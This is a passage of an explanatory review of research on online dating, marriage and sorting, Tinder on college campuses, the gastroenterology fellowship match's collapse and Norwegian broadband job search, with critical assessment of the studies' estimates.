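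However, the result for the less populated states is based on 195 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 62 points. The survey also asked only whether someone had ever used a race filter, not whether they had used one to find a particular partner. Someone in a small town who goes online to find a spouse of their own race will probably turn the filter on, and might have found such a spouse without it by looking harder.

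In the survey, partners met online were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a college degree than partners met offline, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Using an education filter made no detectable difference. Relationships that began online were no more likely to end than the same person's other relationships. Using the American Community Survey, Hwang and colleagues also found no meaningful effect of the platforms' popularity on marriage or divorce rates.

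### Desktop sites and phone apps

Ershov and colleagues measured the use of dating platforms by counting dating sessions per person in each county. They pooled all platforms because many people use several at once. A Comscore panel recorded which websites people visited on their computers from 2002 to 2013, and two panels, Tapestri and Dewey, recorded which apps people opened on their phones from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. They compared each county's sessions per person with the following year's share of all married couples in the county who were alike.

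The table shows the estimated change in each share, in percentage points, for a one-unit rise on the study's scale of use. In an average county, a one-unit rise is roughly a tripling of dating sessions.

| Share of married couples | Desktop sites | Phone apps |
|---|---|---|
| Same race | 0.0 | +7.7 |
| Same education | −4.2 | +0.5 |
| Wife more educated than husband | +3.2 | +1.1 |
| Both employed | −3.8 | −5.3 |
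| Wife not in the labor force | +8.5 | +6.0 |

All the estimates are statistically significant except the desktop estimate for race and the two phone estimates for education. Ershov and colleagues conclude that desktop sites brought together people with different schooling, mostly by pairing women with less educated men. They suggest that phone apps made searching so easy that people could hold out for a partner of their own race. They note that this contradicts surveys commissioned by Tinder.

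The employment results may reflect local economies more than matching. Couples' employment can change without anyone marrying or divorcing, so a regional downturn would lower the share of couples in which both partners work. If the downturn also led more people in neighboring counties to date online, the change would appear in the instrumented estimate as an effect of online dating.

Ershov and colleagues also estimated effects on the number of marriages and divorces in the following year. A 1% increase in the use of desktop sites raised divorces by 0.50% and had no effect on marriages. A 1% increase in the use of phone apps reduced marriages by 0.40% and divorces by 0.33%. Desktop use was associated with more marriages among people under 35 and more divorces among older people. Greater use of apps for LGBTQ users was associated with slightly more marriages. They found no average rise in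 sexually transmitted disease in either period.

They attribute the desktop result to the sites offering married people better alternatives. For phone apps, they suggest that crowding and endless choice led to fewer marriages, and therefore fewer divorces. But the divorce effect comes too soon for that, because most couples who divorce in a given year married years earlier. A 0.40% fall in weddings cannot reduce divorces by nearly as much in the same year. The size of the marriage effect is also hard to accept, since the estimate implies that a 25% increase in app use would reduce the next year's marriages by about 9%. Without the instrument, the estimated effects on marriages and divorces are close to zero in both periods.

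### Why the two studies disagree about race

One possible reason is that Hwang and colleagues measured search interest, while Ershov and colleagues measured use. These can differ because someone who marries after a month on an app adds few sessions, while someone who swipes for years without meeting anyone adds thousands. But when Ershov and colleagues ran an ordinary regression on the same session data, without the instrument, the same-race share rose by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Measuring use instead of interest therefore doesn't produce the large positive effect.

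Another difference is that Hwang and colleagues looked at new marriages and Ershov and colleagues looked at all couples. This affects how large an effect is plausible, because new marriages change the makeup of all couples slowly. For an average county, the phone estimate implies that 20% more app sessions would raise the same-race share of all couples by about 1.1 percentage points. New marriages are only about 3% of the total each year, and about 19% of newlyweds in 2020 had a spouse of another race or ethnicity. Even if every wedding in a year were between two people of the same race, the share among all couples would rise by only about 0.6 points. Effects could build up over several years, and mixed couples could divorce or move away, but the estimate is still very large. The desktop estimate for education has a similar problem.

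The studies also cover different periods, since the phone data begin in 2017, near the end of the period that Hwang and colleagues studied. The effect of apps could have reversed as users or features changed. The studies agree better on older sites, where their periods overlap more. Ershov and colleagues found that desktop sites had no effect on same-race marriage from 2002 to 2013. Hwang and colleagues found that eHarmony reduced it while Match.com and Zoosk increased it, and these effects could add up to about zero.

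The mix of platforms could also determine whether online dating raises or lowers same-race marriage. Ershov and colleagues classified apps by whether they were aimed at people who wanted a serious relationship. About two-thirds of the phone sessions were on such apps, which did not include Tinder or Bumble. If most of the measured use was on apps that resemble Match.com more than Tinder, a small increase in same-race marriage would fit the estimates of Hwang and colleagues. That increase would still be a fraction of a percentage point for new marriages, far smaller than the effect Ershov and colleagues report for all couples.

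The instrument is the most likely source of the conflict. With it, the estimated effect of phone apps on the same-race share is 7.7 points, about 40 times the ordinary estimate. Ershov and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to random errors in measuring use, which push ordinary estimates toward zero. If that were the only cause, about 97% of the variation in measured use would have to be error. The instrument's weakness is more worrying. By a common rule of thumb, an instrument should score at least 10 on a standard test of strength, but in the phone regressions for sorting it scores about 2.

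Ershov and colleagues also tested whether the characteristics of neighboring counties predict the outcome, a test that remains valid with a weak instrument. These characteristics predict the same-race share in the phone period, which appears to support an effect of online dating, but they also predict it in the desktop period, when the estimated effect is zero. In the desktop period, they must therefore be related to the share in some other way, and the same could be true in the phone period.

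Changes in who lives in a county are one such route. Ershov and colleagues report that the same rise in phone use increased the share of couples who were both White by 19.8 points and the share who were both Black by 4.4 points. These add up to about 24 points, but the share of all same-race couples rose by only 7.7. For the totals to match, the share of same-race couples from other groups would have to fall by more than 16 points, but they make up only about 10% of couples. The study's controls include population, income, age and sex but not racial makeup, which Hwang and colleagues do control for. If a county diversifies more slowly than others, its share of same-race couples will rise relative to theirs even if nobody's choice of partner changes.

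The estimate for phone apps is weak evidence that they increased racial sorting. The Tinder estimate is better evidence for a small increase in mixed marriage, but it is uncertain and its size is implausible, so the true effect could be close to zero.

### A flat trend while online dating spread

Cheremukhin and colleagues avoid the problem of comparing places by following newlyweds and single people aged 21 to 40 nationwide. From 2008 to 2021, most of their measures of preferences and sorting showed no trend. Sorting by race weakened slightly, and both men and women became slightly more selective about age.

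From 1960 to 2020, people became less selective about race and more selective about income and skill. Most of these changes happened before phone apps existed.

The flat trend can coexist with a fall in same-race marriage because the model accounts for how many single people of each type there are. If the number of Hispanic and Asian singles grows, mixed marriages can become more common even if people search as before. The main version also uses only two racial groups, one combining White and Asian people and the other combining Hispanic and Black people, because finer divisions would leave too many empty cells. A marriage between a White and an Asian person therefore counts as a marriage within a group.

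Opposing effects can also cancel out in a national trend. If Tinder reduced same-race marriage while Match.com and Zoosk increased it, as Hwang and colleagues estimate, the national rate might not change. A one-point effect would also be hard to see in an index that combines several traits. But the data make a large, uniform effect unlikely, such as the increase in sorting by education, race and income that Cheremukhin and colleagues found when they simulated cutting the burden of search to a third.

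They may also have expected too large a change. They write that less than a tenth of marriages began online in 2008 and more than half by 2018, but their introduction gives 20% for 2008 and nearly 50% for 2017. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 39% of different-sex couples who met in 2017 met online. Many of the couples who married that year had met earlier, when the share was lower.

### How a finding about inequality became a story about apps

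Cheremukhin and colleagues also estimated how much sorting in marriage adds to income inequality between households. They assigned each type of couple in their model incomes drawn from real couples of that type, then compared the actual pattern of marriages with one in which people paired at random. In 1960 and 1980 the two patterns produced about the same inequality. In recent years the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1, was about 0.03 higher under the actual pattern. The researchers conclude that stronger sorting accounts for about half of the rise in inequality among married households between 1980 and 2020. Education and skill each explain about a third of sorting's contribution, income and age about 15% each, and race almost none.

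They considered several causes for the stronger sorting. Easier search should have made people more selective overall, but that did not happen. Growing segregation between neighborhoods and workplaces should have produced a different pattern of estimated preferences than they found. Changes in the numbers of people of each type had little effect, since sorting hardly changed when they put the 1980 educational mix back into the model. The remaining explanation was a change in whom people wanted to marry.

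Cheremukhin and colleagues attribute this to women's gains in education and paid work. In 1960 and 1980, many men in their model pursued women with the least education, skill and income, which the researchers interpret as a preference for wives who would run the household. By 2020 fewer men did so, and both sexes searched more among people with similar education. That explanation fits the timing, but the researchers reached it largely by elimination, and the estimated preferences also reflect anything else the model leaves out.

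The press reported almost the opposite. In *Online dating lets us look for similar education levels*, a Bloomberg story that *Fortune* carried, Tanzi (2024) wrote that online dating might be partly to blame for rising inequality. According to the story, Americans had increasingly married people like themselves since dating apps appeared, which explained about half of the rise in household inequality from 1980 to 2020, and the predominance of online apps had raised the Gini coefficient by three percentage points.

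The dates make that unlikely, since the period begins in 1980, fifteen years before Match.com opened and more than thirty before Tinder. The half refers to all the growth in sorting over those forty years, and the three points are the difference between today's marriages and random pairing, however couples met. While dating apps spread, the contribution of sorting to inequality was stable apart from a small upward trend. Cheremukhin and colleagues had rejected easier search as the cause.

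Tanzi also reported that men had recently become slightly more selective about education. In the paper, dated two days after the article, men became marginally less selective.

### Couples who met online in other countries

Most research outside the United States compares couples who met online with couples who met in other ways. Soohyung Lee's *Effect of Online Dating on Assortative Mating* (2016) studies users of a private dating platform in South Korea. According to Hwang and colleagues, Lee found that online dating reduced sorting by occupation and distance but increased it by education and other demographic traits. That pattern makes sense if people used to meet through work and their neighborhoods, while online profiles make education easy to see. In contrast, Ershov and colleagues found that American desktop dating sites seemed to reduce sorting by education.

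Reuben Thomas's *Online Exogamy Reconsidered* (2020) reports that US couples who met online were more likely to differ in race, religion and whether they had a college degree, although they were closer in age. Gina Potarca's *Does the Internet Affect Assortative Mating?* (2017), which covers the United States and Germany, also links online dating to more mixed couples. However, Ershov and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Rosenfeld and Thomas in which interracial couples were equally likely to have met online and offline.

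All these comparisons have a selection problem, because people who date online differ from people who don't. In the survey by Hwang and colleagues, online daters were younger, had higher incomes and were more likely to live in densely populated places. Suppose 25% of couples in cities and 10% of couples elsewhere are mixed, however they met. If 70% of the couples who met online live in cities, and 40% of those who met offline do, then 20.5% of the online couples will be mixed and 16% of the offline couples. This 4.5-point gap comes entirely from where the couples live. Researchers can adjust for location, but openness to people from other backgrounds is harder to measure, and it may make people more likely both to date online and to enter a mixed marriage.

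Surveys of existing couples also miss those who have split up. Couples who met online have usually been together for less time, because online dating is newer. If mixed couples separate more often, many long-standing mixed couples will be missing from the offline group, and meeting online will seem to produce more mixed couples. The same difficulties apply to Qian and Hu's Canadian study, which relates how couples met to how alike they are.

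The effect of who meets whom is easier to measure when people cannot choose whom they meet. Hwang and colleagues cite a study of speed dating in Britain by Michèle Belot and Marco Francesconi, which found that whom participants asked out often depended more on who happened to be at the event than on their own preferences.

Marc Goñi's *Assortative Matching at the Top of the Distribution* (2022) studies a much older British marriage market, the London Season, an annual round of balls and parties at which aristocratic families introduced their daughters to suitable men. Queen Victoria's mourning for Prince Albert interrupted the Season from 1861 to 1863. Goñi compared women who were at the usual age for marrying during those years with women who were slightly older or younger. The interruption increased marriages between the aristocracy and commoners by 40% and reduced sorting by landed wealth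 by 30%. The Season had helped aristocrats find one another and kept everyone else out, much as filters do on a dating platform. An app without filters makes searching easier but leaves the pool open, so Goñi's result applies less to Tinder than to platforms that let people exclude whole groups.

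## Have dating apps changed whether people form and keep lasting relationships?

Measures of sorting leave out everyone without a partner. An app could change how many couples there are, how soon they commit and how long they stay together without changing the mix of couples. Theory does not predict the direction of these changes, because when it is easier to meet people, they also become more selective. The most detailed evidence comes from American college students, few of whom are married. The evidence on marriage and divorce comes from comparisons between places, and the results conflict.

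### What Tinder changed on campus

Tinder's early marketing relied on people who already knew one another. Whitney Wolfe Herd, then its head of marketing, would have the women in a sorority install the app, then go to the associated fraternity, where the men opened it and saw women they knew. Büyükeren and colleagues cite an account that Tinder had fewer than 5,000 users before she toured the country this way and about 15,000 afterward. Tinder's representative at Tufts University threw fraternity parties that admitted only people who had downloaded the app.

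Comparing fraternity and sorority members with their classmates makes sense only if members used Tinder more. College newspapers and phone records support this indirectly. Colleges with fraternities and sororities were 14.5 percentage points more likely to have published an article about Tinder between 2013 and 2016. In 2017–18, an average of 1.2% of phones near the colleges studied opened Tinder on a given day, and the rate was 0.3 percentage points higher near colleges with these societies. Both of these comparisons are between colleges. The only comparison of members with other students at the same college is the Tufts representative's estimate of a 40-point gap in use.

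The outcome data come from the National College Health Assessment, an anonymous survey that colleges run each semester. Between 2008 and 2019, about 1.1 million full-time undergraduate responses were collected at some 500 colleges, about 11% of them from fraternity or sorority members. Before the launch, sexual activity followed parallel trends among members and non-members. The table shows how much more members' answers changed after the launch than non-members' did.

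| Outcome | Average, all students | Extra change among members |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.49 | +0.22 |
| Had sex in the past year | 67.4% | +3.1 points |
| In a relationship | 47.3% | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Living with a partner | 11.4% | −0.3 points (not significant) |
| Abusive relationship in the past year | 10.5% | 0.0 points (not significant) |
| Sexual assault in the past year | 8.7% | +1.9 points |
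| Chlamydia diagnosis or treatment in the past year | 1.3% | +0.6 points |

If fraternity and sorority members' use of Tinder really was 40 percentage points higher than their classmates', 0.22 more partners per member works out to about 0.55 more per additional user. The gap between members and classmates had not closed four years after the launch. Each semester's survey covered a new set of students, many of whom had just become old enough to use the app, and Tinder kept recruiting through fraternities and sororities.

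The estimated effect on cohabitation is close to zero, with a fairly narrow range from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.1, so a large increase in members living with a partner is very unlikely. Members were also no more likely than before to report difficult relationships. Büyükeren and colleagues link this pattern to a theory by Antler and colleagues, in which people who can easily meet someone new date more partners and spend less time with each. The survey data include the number of sexual partners but not how long each relationship lasted, so the data can test only half of that prediction.

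Sexual activity also became more unequal. The share of members with more than eight partners in a year rose by 0.6 percentage points, about a third of the survey average of 1.7%, while the share with any partner rose by about a twentieth of its average. The increases were larger for men. Büyükeren and colleagues compare this to a bigger market letting a few star performers reach a much larger audience. But the share of members with no partner fell by 3.1 points, while the share with three or more rose by 3.4 and the shares with one or two barely changed.

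Members' reports of sexual assault rose by about a fifth of the survey average, and their reports of chlamydia by nearly half. More testing may explain some of the rise in chlamydia, since the share of members who had ever taken an HIV test also rose, by 1.6 percentage points. Greater willingness to report could explain the rise in reported assaults only if it grew faster among members than among their classmates. Members' mental health improved slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations on an index of ten symptoms, mostly among women. Büyükeren and colleagues suggest that the extra romantic attention improved their self-image.

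### A different result for other students

Tinder could have had an effect even where the table shows zero. If it had raised members' and their classmates' chances of moving in with a partner by the same amount, the two groups would not differ. Members' influence on their classmates probably did not conceal much of an effect, because the estimates hardly changed when Büyükeren and colleagues limited the comparison group to non-members on campuses with very few members.

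A second comparison measures the spillovers directly, by testing whether outcomes changed more after 2013 at colleges where a larger share of students belonged to a fraternity or sorority. Among non-members, the number of sexual partners rose by 0.233 times that share. The average share is 10.4%, so the spillover at a typical college is 0.233 × 0.104, or about 0.02 partners. That is a tenth of the effect on members, too small to distort the first comparison much.

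The same method gives a different answer on commitment. Cohabitation rose more at colleges where a larger share of students belonged to fraternities and sororities, and the increase was among students who did not belong to one. For the whole student body, the estimate is 4.4 percentage points for a rise in the share of members from zero to 100%, or about half a point at a typical college, where 11% of students live with a partner. The half-point figure is safer than Büyükeren and colleagues' other calculation, that moving a college from the 25th percentile of Tinder use to the median would raise cohabitation by 2.1 points. Producing that change in use would require the share of members to go from zero to 47%, which is about the highest in their data.

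This design is weaker than the first one because it can't control for everything that happened on a campus in a given semester. If rents rose faster after 2013 in the towns around colleges with many fraternities, more students there would have moved in together even without Tinder. The comparison also misses non-members who would have downloaded the app even if they knew no one in a fraternity.

If the result is right, the most likely reason is that the two groups already differed in how easily they could meet people. Members met people at parties and mixers, so the app mainly gave them more partners. Students outside that social life had fewer ways to meet anyone, and the app may have helped some of them find a partner they would not otherwise have found. Ershov and colleagues' finding that apps for LGBTQ users were associated with slightly more marriages fits this explanation, because those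 users have fewer potential partners around them.

### Marriage and divorce across places

Early internet access seems to have increased marriage among young adults. In *The impact of Internet diffusion on marriage rates*, Bellou (2015) used differences in when and how fast home broadband spread across the United States, and found that it significantly raised marriage rates among people aged 21 to 30. She also found some evidence that the internet was replacing introductions through family and friends. Her data cover 2000 to 2005, when few couples met online by later standards. According to *Search and Mating*, a summary from IZA, the labor-research institute that first published her paper, 11% of couples who met in 1999–2003 met online, as did 20% of those who met in 2004–2006.

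Broadband may affect marriage through work and not only through dating sites, because it helps people find jobs and a steady job makes it easier to marry. Ershov and colleagues studied dating sites directly, in a period that overlaps with Bellou's, and found that more use was associated with more marriages among people under 35. The two results support each other, but neither shows that these people would have stayed single without the internet, because someone who marries at 27 instead of 33 raises the marriage rate of people in their twenties as much as someone who would otherwise never have married.

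The study of Tinder closest to this question is *Dating apps and marriage rates* (2026) by Sunmi Jung and Lester Lusher. According to Hwang and colleagues, Jung and Lusher used Google searches for "Tinder" to measure each place's exposure to the app, and found no effect on marriage rates but more divorce and separation. To check this measure, they showed that people in states with more Tinder searches in 2013 also spent more on dating apps in 2024.

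| Study | Exposure | Marriages | Divorces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellou | Home broadband, 2000–2005 | More, at ages 21–30 | Not studied |
| Ershov and colleagues | Desktop dating sites, 2002–2013 | No change | More |
| Jung and Lusher | Searches for Tinder | No change | More |
| Ershov and colleagues | Phone app sessions, 2017–2023 | Fewer | Fewer |

Jung and Lusher found more divorce where Tinder was popular, whereas Ershov and colleagues found less where people used phone apps more. One possible reason for the difference is that Jung and Lusher measured only one app, so their estimate can include the effects of rival apps. Divorce may also lead to Tinder searches, because people whose marriages are ending have a reason to look for the app. A state where more couples were separating would then have more searches even if Tinder had not caused any of the separations.

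Even if the increase in divorce is real, it would not contradict the finding by Hwang and colleagues that relationships begun online are no more likely to end than the same person's other relationships. Their survey compares couples by how they met. An app that shows married people that they have alternatives could break up couples who met at school or at church, and those couples would be in the offline group.

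### Could doubling app use prevent a quarter of marriages?

Ershov and colleagues estimate that 1% more use of phone dating apps lowers the next year's marriages by 0.40%, which makes their result the outlier on marriage. If that relationship holds for larger changes, doubling app use would cut marriages by nearly a quarter (2<sup>−0.40</sup> ≈ 0.76), or almost half a million weddings a year.

The national totals published by the National Center for Health Statistics have not fallen by that much, except in the first year of the pandemic.

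| Year | Marriages (millions) | Marriages per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2.08 | 6.8 |
| 2017 | 2.24 | 6.9 |
| 2018 | 2.13 | 6.5 |
| 2019 | 2.02 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 1.68 | 5.1 |
| 2021 | 1.99 | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 2.07 | 6.2 |
| 2023 | 2.04 | 6.1 |

Between 2017 and 2023 the rate fell by 12%, half the fall that the estimate implies for a doubling of use. Nobody knows how much use changed over those years, because Ershov and colleagues had to join two panels that record it on different scales. The first averages 20 to 60 sessions per person a year, and the second 170 to 270. If the estimate were right and nothing else affected the rate, a rise in use of about 36% would explain the whole fall. A rise of that size is possible, since the fall was complete by 2019 and use was probably still growing until then.

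The years on either side fit much worse. Dating apps grew from almost nothing to a mass market between 2013 and 2017. In Pew Research Center surveys cited by Büyükeren and colleagues, the share of adults aged 18 to 24 who had used online dating rose from 10% to 27% in two years. The marriage rate did not fall over that period. Ershov and colleagues report that app use declined steadily after 2019. If it fell across the whole range in the second panel, from 270 sessions to 170, marriages should have risen by about 20%, but the marriage rate in 2023 was the same as in 2019.

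The estimate also implies a large effect on people who use apps. Suppose that in 40% of the marriages due next year, at least one partner is now on an app, and that use doubles because these people open their apps twice as often. For all marriages to fall by 24%, 60% of the couples with an app user would have to not marry. Yet probably a quarter to a third of new couples meet on apps and dating sites.

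The national totals alone are not enough to disprove the estimate. Ershov and colleagues compare counties after removing each year's national change, so another force could have raised marriages everywhere while apps lowered them. That force would have had to be strong while apps were spreading and then weaken as their use declined. The estimate is much more likely to be too large, especially since it is close to zero without the instrument from neighboring counties.

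Dating apps could still have a small effect on marriage. If a 1% increase in app use lowered the number of marriages by 0.05%, doubling use would reduce marriages by about 3%, or 70,000 a year. No one could pick out an effect of that size from the national figures, since the total fell by more than 100,000 between 2018 and 2019 alone.

### Why student surveys cannot show who will marry

The average student in the college survey was 21. According to the Census Bureau, the median age at first marriage is now about 28 for women and 30 for men. Büyükeren and colleagues measured cohabitation because marriage was rare among the students and the surveys did not yet ask about committed relationships. Living with a partner at 21 may lead to marriage, but it also depends on rent, whether the college provides dormitories and what parents will accept.

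The survey cannot track students into later life either, because it is anonymous and questions different students each time. Suppose that without apps 55% of a generation would marry by age 30 and 80% by age 45. Each row below is compatible with the campus findings, which include more partners at 20 and no change in the share of members living with a partner.

| | Married by 30 | Married by 45 |
|---|---|---|
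| No apps | 55% | 80% |
| Some users marry later | 45% | 80% |
| Some users marry different people | 55% | 80% |
| Some users never marry | 45% | 70% |

Even by surveying the same people at 30, researchers could not tell who will marry later and who never will. The third row looks the same as the first at every age, and a researcher would need to know who the spouses were to see a difference. Following Tinder's first college users would require linking the colleges people attended to their later marriage records, then comparing graduates of colleges with many fraternity and sorority members to graduates of colleges with few. Students who started college in fall 2013 were born around 1995, so they will not turn 45 until about 2040.

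## Have matching systems made workers more mobile?

Careers are easier to trace than relationships because employers, governments and professional bodies record who worked where. Two sets of these records help show whether matching systems have made workers more mobile. One covers American doctors as a clearinghouse opened, collapsed and reopened, and the other covers Norwegian workers and employers as broadband brought online job search to one municipality after another.

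### A clearinghouse that collapsed

In the United States, future gastroenterologists (specialists in diseases of the digestive system) spend three years as hospital residents in internal medicine and then become fellows. Fellowships lasted two years until 1996 and have lasted three since. Before 1986, each program chose when to hire its fellows. A program that hired first could get the best candidates, so its rivals hired even earlier, until programs were hiring well over a year before the job began. Economists call this unraveling. Many offers were "exploding", meaning they expired almost as soon as candidates received them. The profession set common hiring dates, but programs ignored them. In 1986 it adopted a clearinghouse, which ran the deferred acceptance algorithm about a year before each group of fellowships began.

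Exploding offers, which expire quickly, can tie doctors to the hospital where they already work. Suppose a resident values a fellowship at their own hospital at 6 and one in a distant city at 10, and has a 50% chance of getting the distant one. Their own hospital wants an answer this week, but the distant program will not decide for two months. If the resident has no other option, refusing the home offer is worth 5 on average, so they stay. In a clearinghouse, the resident can rank the distant program first and the home hospital second. If the home hospital still wants them, they get 10 half the time and 6 the other half, which averages 8.

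The clearinghouse worked well for about a decade. Then the specialty's leaders decided that the country was training too many gastroenterologists and set out to cut the number of fellows by 25–50% over five years. The third year of training also became compulsory. The number of applicants fell even faster than the number of posts. Niederle and Roth (2003) give the figures for the collapse in *Unraveling Reduces Mobility in a Labor Market*.

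| Year of match | Posts advertised | Share withdrawn before the match | Applicants per post in the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 351 | 4% | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 313 | 5% | 0.9 |
| 1997 | 254 | 16% | 1.1 |
| 1998 | 178 | 44% | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 35 | 60% | not reported |

Gastroenterology had no fellowship match in 2000. A shortage of applicants cannot fully explain the collapse, because infectious-disease specialists run a successful match in which posts regularly outnumber applicants. In *The collapse of a medical labor clearinghouse*, McKinney, Niederle and Roth (2003) knew of only three failures among about a hundred markets with stable clearinghouses. They recreated the shortage in laboratory experiments, and the match collapsed only when employers learned of the shortage before applicants did. In 1996, programs could see that they were receiving few applications, but applicants still believed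 that posts were scarce, so they accepted early offers.

Without the clearinghouse, hiring became hurried again. *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement, Wages, and Hiring Practices* (Niederle and Roth, 2007) describes a January 2005 survey that 64 programs answered at least in part. About 60% had made an offer that required a reply within a week, and 21% said no candidate had taken longer than an hour to respond. Fewer than 60% of programs had an offer open at any point in the season, so candidates could rarely compare many offers.

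### Where the fellows went

To measure mobility, Niederle and Roth bought career records from the American Medical Association that included 9,180 doctors who had completed a residency and then a gastroenterology fellowship in the United States after 1977. They counted how many had changed hospital, city or state between residency and fellowship, and grouped them by the year they finished the fellowship. Doctors who finished between 1989 and 2000 had applied while the match was working, and those who finished between 2001 and 2003 had applied from 1997 onward, as it broke down.

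The table shows the change in the share of fellows who moved, in percentage points.

| Comparison | To another hospital | To another city | To another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1980–88 (no match) to 1989–94 (match) | +5.2 | +3.2 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| From 1989–94 to 1995–2000 (match) | +5.3 | +5.4 | +5.3 |
| From 1995–2000 to 2001–03 (after the collapse) | −9.6 | −5.8 (not significant) | −2.6 (not significant) |

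Over the twelve years of the match, the share of fellows who changed hospital averaged 7.9 percentage points higher than before it. The share rose in two steps of about five points each, perhaps because programs and applicants took years to trust the system. Clearinghouses in laboratory experiments also gained participants gradually. After the match collapsed, the share fell almost to its old level.

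A steady trend in doctors' willingness to move would not have reversed when the match failed, but the match might have attracted doctors who were already more mobile. To check this, Niederle and Roth looked at the same doctors' earlier move from medical school to residency. They left out graduates of foreign medical schools, which reduced the sample to 6,789. If the match had attracted more mobile doctors, mobility in this earlier move should also have risen and fallen with the match. It rose slightly over the whole period and did not drop after the match collapsed.

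Hospital mergers could also be miscounted as moves, since a hospital that changes its name looks like a new employer. Dropping each hospital's first three years of data did not change the overall pattern. The match had a larger effect at programs with many fellows, which tend to be more prestigious.

### How firm is the result?

The evidence from after the collapse covers only three years. Niederle and Roth treated each year as one observation, so they found the fall in moves between hospitals by comparing three years with six. Their test result implies that moves were less common in all three later years than in any of the six earlier ones. If the collapse had made no difference, a separation this complete would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

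The first of those three years, 1997, is also a poor example of a market without a match, because the clearinghouse still filled about 180 of the 254 posts that programs had first advertised. Most of that year's fellows therefore went through it, yet fewer of them changed hospital than in any of the previous six years. Applicants were also scarcer than in the early 1990s, programs were cutting posts, and fellowships had become a year longer, and these changes may have kept doctors at the same hospital too.

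The distances doctors moved are also puzzling. Anyone who moves to another state also changes city and hospital, so subtracting the columns shows how far people went. Between the years before the match and its later years, the share who changed hospital rose by 10.5 percentage points, and 6.7 of those points were moves to another state. After the match collapsed, the share fell by 9.6 points, of which only 2.6 were moves to another state. If the match had caused both changes, moves to another state should account for a similar part of each. Long-distance moves may have been rising for another reason, or three years may be too few to show the pattern. Niederle and Roth conclude that the match made the market more national, but there is stronger evidence that it led fewer doctors to stay at their own hospital.

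Mobility can also change this much while a match stays in place. *COVID-19 and the Otolaryngology Match* reports that the share of new ear, nose and throat residents who stayed at the program affiliated with their medical school rose from 20% in 2020 to 29% in 2021. But the pandemic did not have this effect everywhere. *Internally Filled Fellowship Positions in Obstetrics and Gynecology Before and After 2020* found that the share of fellowships going to internal candidates stayed about the same after an abrupt switch to virtual interviews.

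### Pay and who gains

In 2002, three former residents sued the organizations behind the medical matches, claiming that the system held down pay. Niederle and Roth compared pay at 1,148 fellowship programs in internal medicine specialties with and without a match. Average pay was about $42,000 a year. Specialties with a match paid $208 more, which is within the margin of error. Within the same hospital, they paid $344 more, less than 1% of salary.

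This comparison cannot rule out every effect on pay. If a hospital pays all its fellows on one scale, and the match lowers that scale, fellows in specialties without a match will earn less too. The survey of gastroenterology programs gives a more direct reason to doubt the lawsuit's claim. In 2005, years after the match ended, 94% of the program directors who answered paid all their fellows the same, and none adjusted an offer to beat a rival's. Congress protected medical matches from antitrust suits in 2004, and the court dismissed the case.

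More mobility is not always better, since some doctors want to stay where they are. But a clearinghouse will always match a resident and a home hospital that rank each other first, so Niederle and Roth argue that the extra doctors who stayed put after the collapse suggest a loss of efficiency. Some hospitals gain from that loss. In *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Market* (2005), Niederle and Roth note that less competitive programs could keep their hospital's best residents when hiring was early and local, and might lose them in a national match.

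### Did mobility recover after 2006?

The gastroenterology match returned in June 2006 with a rule that let applicants turn down an early offer they had accepted and enter the match, so programs had less to gain from making early offers. In its second year, the match filled 313 of 325 posts, according to Niederle, Proctor and Roth's *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Match* (2008). In the last survey before the restart, half of the programs had started interviewing by about 21 months before the job began. In the second year of the new match, half had started by about 17 months before. The whole process later moved closer to the start date, and a doctor quoted in *update on gastroenterology match* (2016) put the match six to seven months before fellowships begin. In 2026, 1,247 applicants competed for 759 posts, according to Becker's ASC's *The 2026 GI fellowship match in 15 numbers*, about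 the same ratio as in the early 1990s.

The effect on mobility is much less clear. Atsawarungruangkit, Chenbhanich and colleagues (2018), in *Landing a GI Fellowship*, looked up 1,489 gastroenterologists who finished, or were due to finish, their fellowships between 2010 and 2019. About 40% did their fellowship at the hospital where they had done their residency, and 53% stayed in the same state. Nearly all of them applied after the match had returned, since the first fellows hired through the new match started in 2007 and finished in 2010. The study has no comparable figures for fellows hired just before the match returned, so it cannot show whether mobility recovered. The share who stayed at the same hospital was similar in pain medicine, at 37% of fellows in 2019–20, according to *The pain medicine fellowship landscape, an observational analysis*.

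A researcher could answer the question with the records that Niederle and Roth used, by comparing doctors who finished between 2001 and 2009 with those who finished from 2010 onward. Their move from medical school to residency would again serve as a check. If the match increases mobility, the share who change hospital should be several percentage points higher in the later group.

### Broadband reaches Norway

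Online job search is a much looser matching system, since it shows people more openings but leaves offers to employers. In the early 2000s, Norway's government set out to bring broadband to every household and business. Because funding was limited and the terrain was difficult, broadband reached different places at different times. Average coverage across 420 municipalities rose from almost nothing in 2000 to nearly 40% in early 2004 and more than 80% in early 2006.

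Bhuller, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *The Internet, Search Frictions and Aggregate Unemployment*, used this rollout to estimate the effect of going from no broadband coverage to full coverage. Larger and more urban municipalities got broadband sooner, but local unemployment, income and industry did not predict the timing. Full coverage raised the share of firms that advertised on Finn.no, Norway's main job board, by 20 percentage points, from 28%.

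| Outcome | Average | Effect of full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Days a vacancy stays open | 15.2 | −1.4 (9%) |
| Employers reporting trouble hiring | 20.5% | −2.7 points |
| Unemployed people who find work in the next two years | 65.9% | +1.6 points |
| Monthly pay in the first job after unemployment | $2,061 | +$124 (6%) |
| Months spent in that job | 7.3 | +0.4 |
| Employed people who change employer in the next two years | 14.1% | +0.1 points (not significant) |
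| Monthly pay of employed people | $4,347 | +$20 (not significant) |

The 6% rise in starting pay includes people who found no job, counted as earning nothing, so part of the rise comes from more people finding work. If those extra workers earned average pay, wages in the new jobs rose by about 3.5%.

If broadband raised pay by making workers more productive rather than by improving matching, people who already had jobs should have gained too. Their pay rose by only 0.5%, which supports the matching explanation. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 3% to a rise of nearly 4%, so a productivity gain of 3.5% for everyone would also fit the data.

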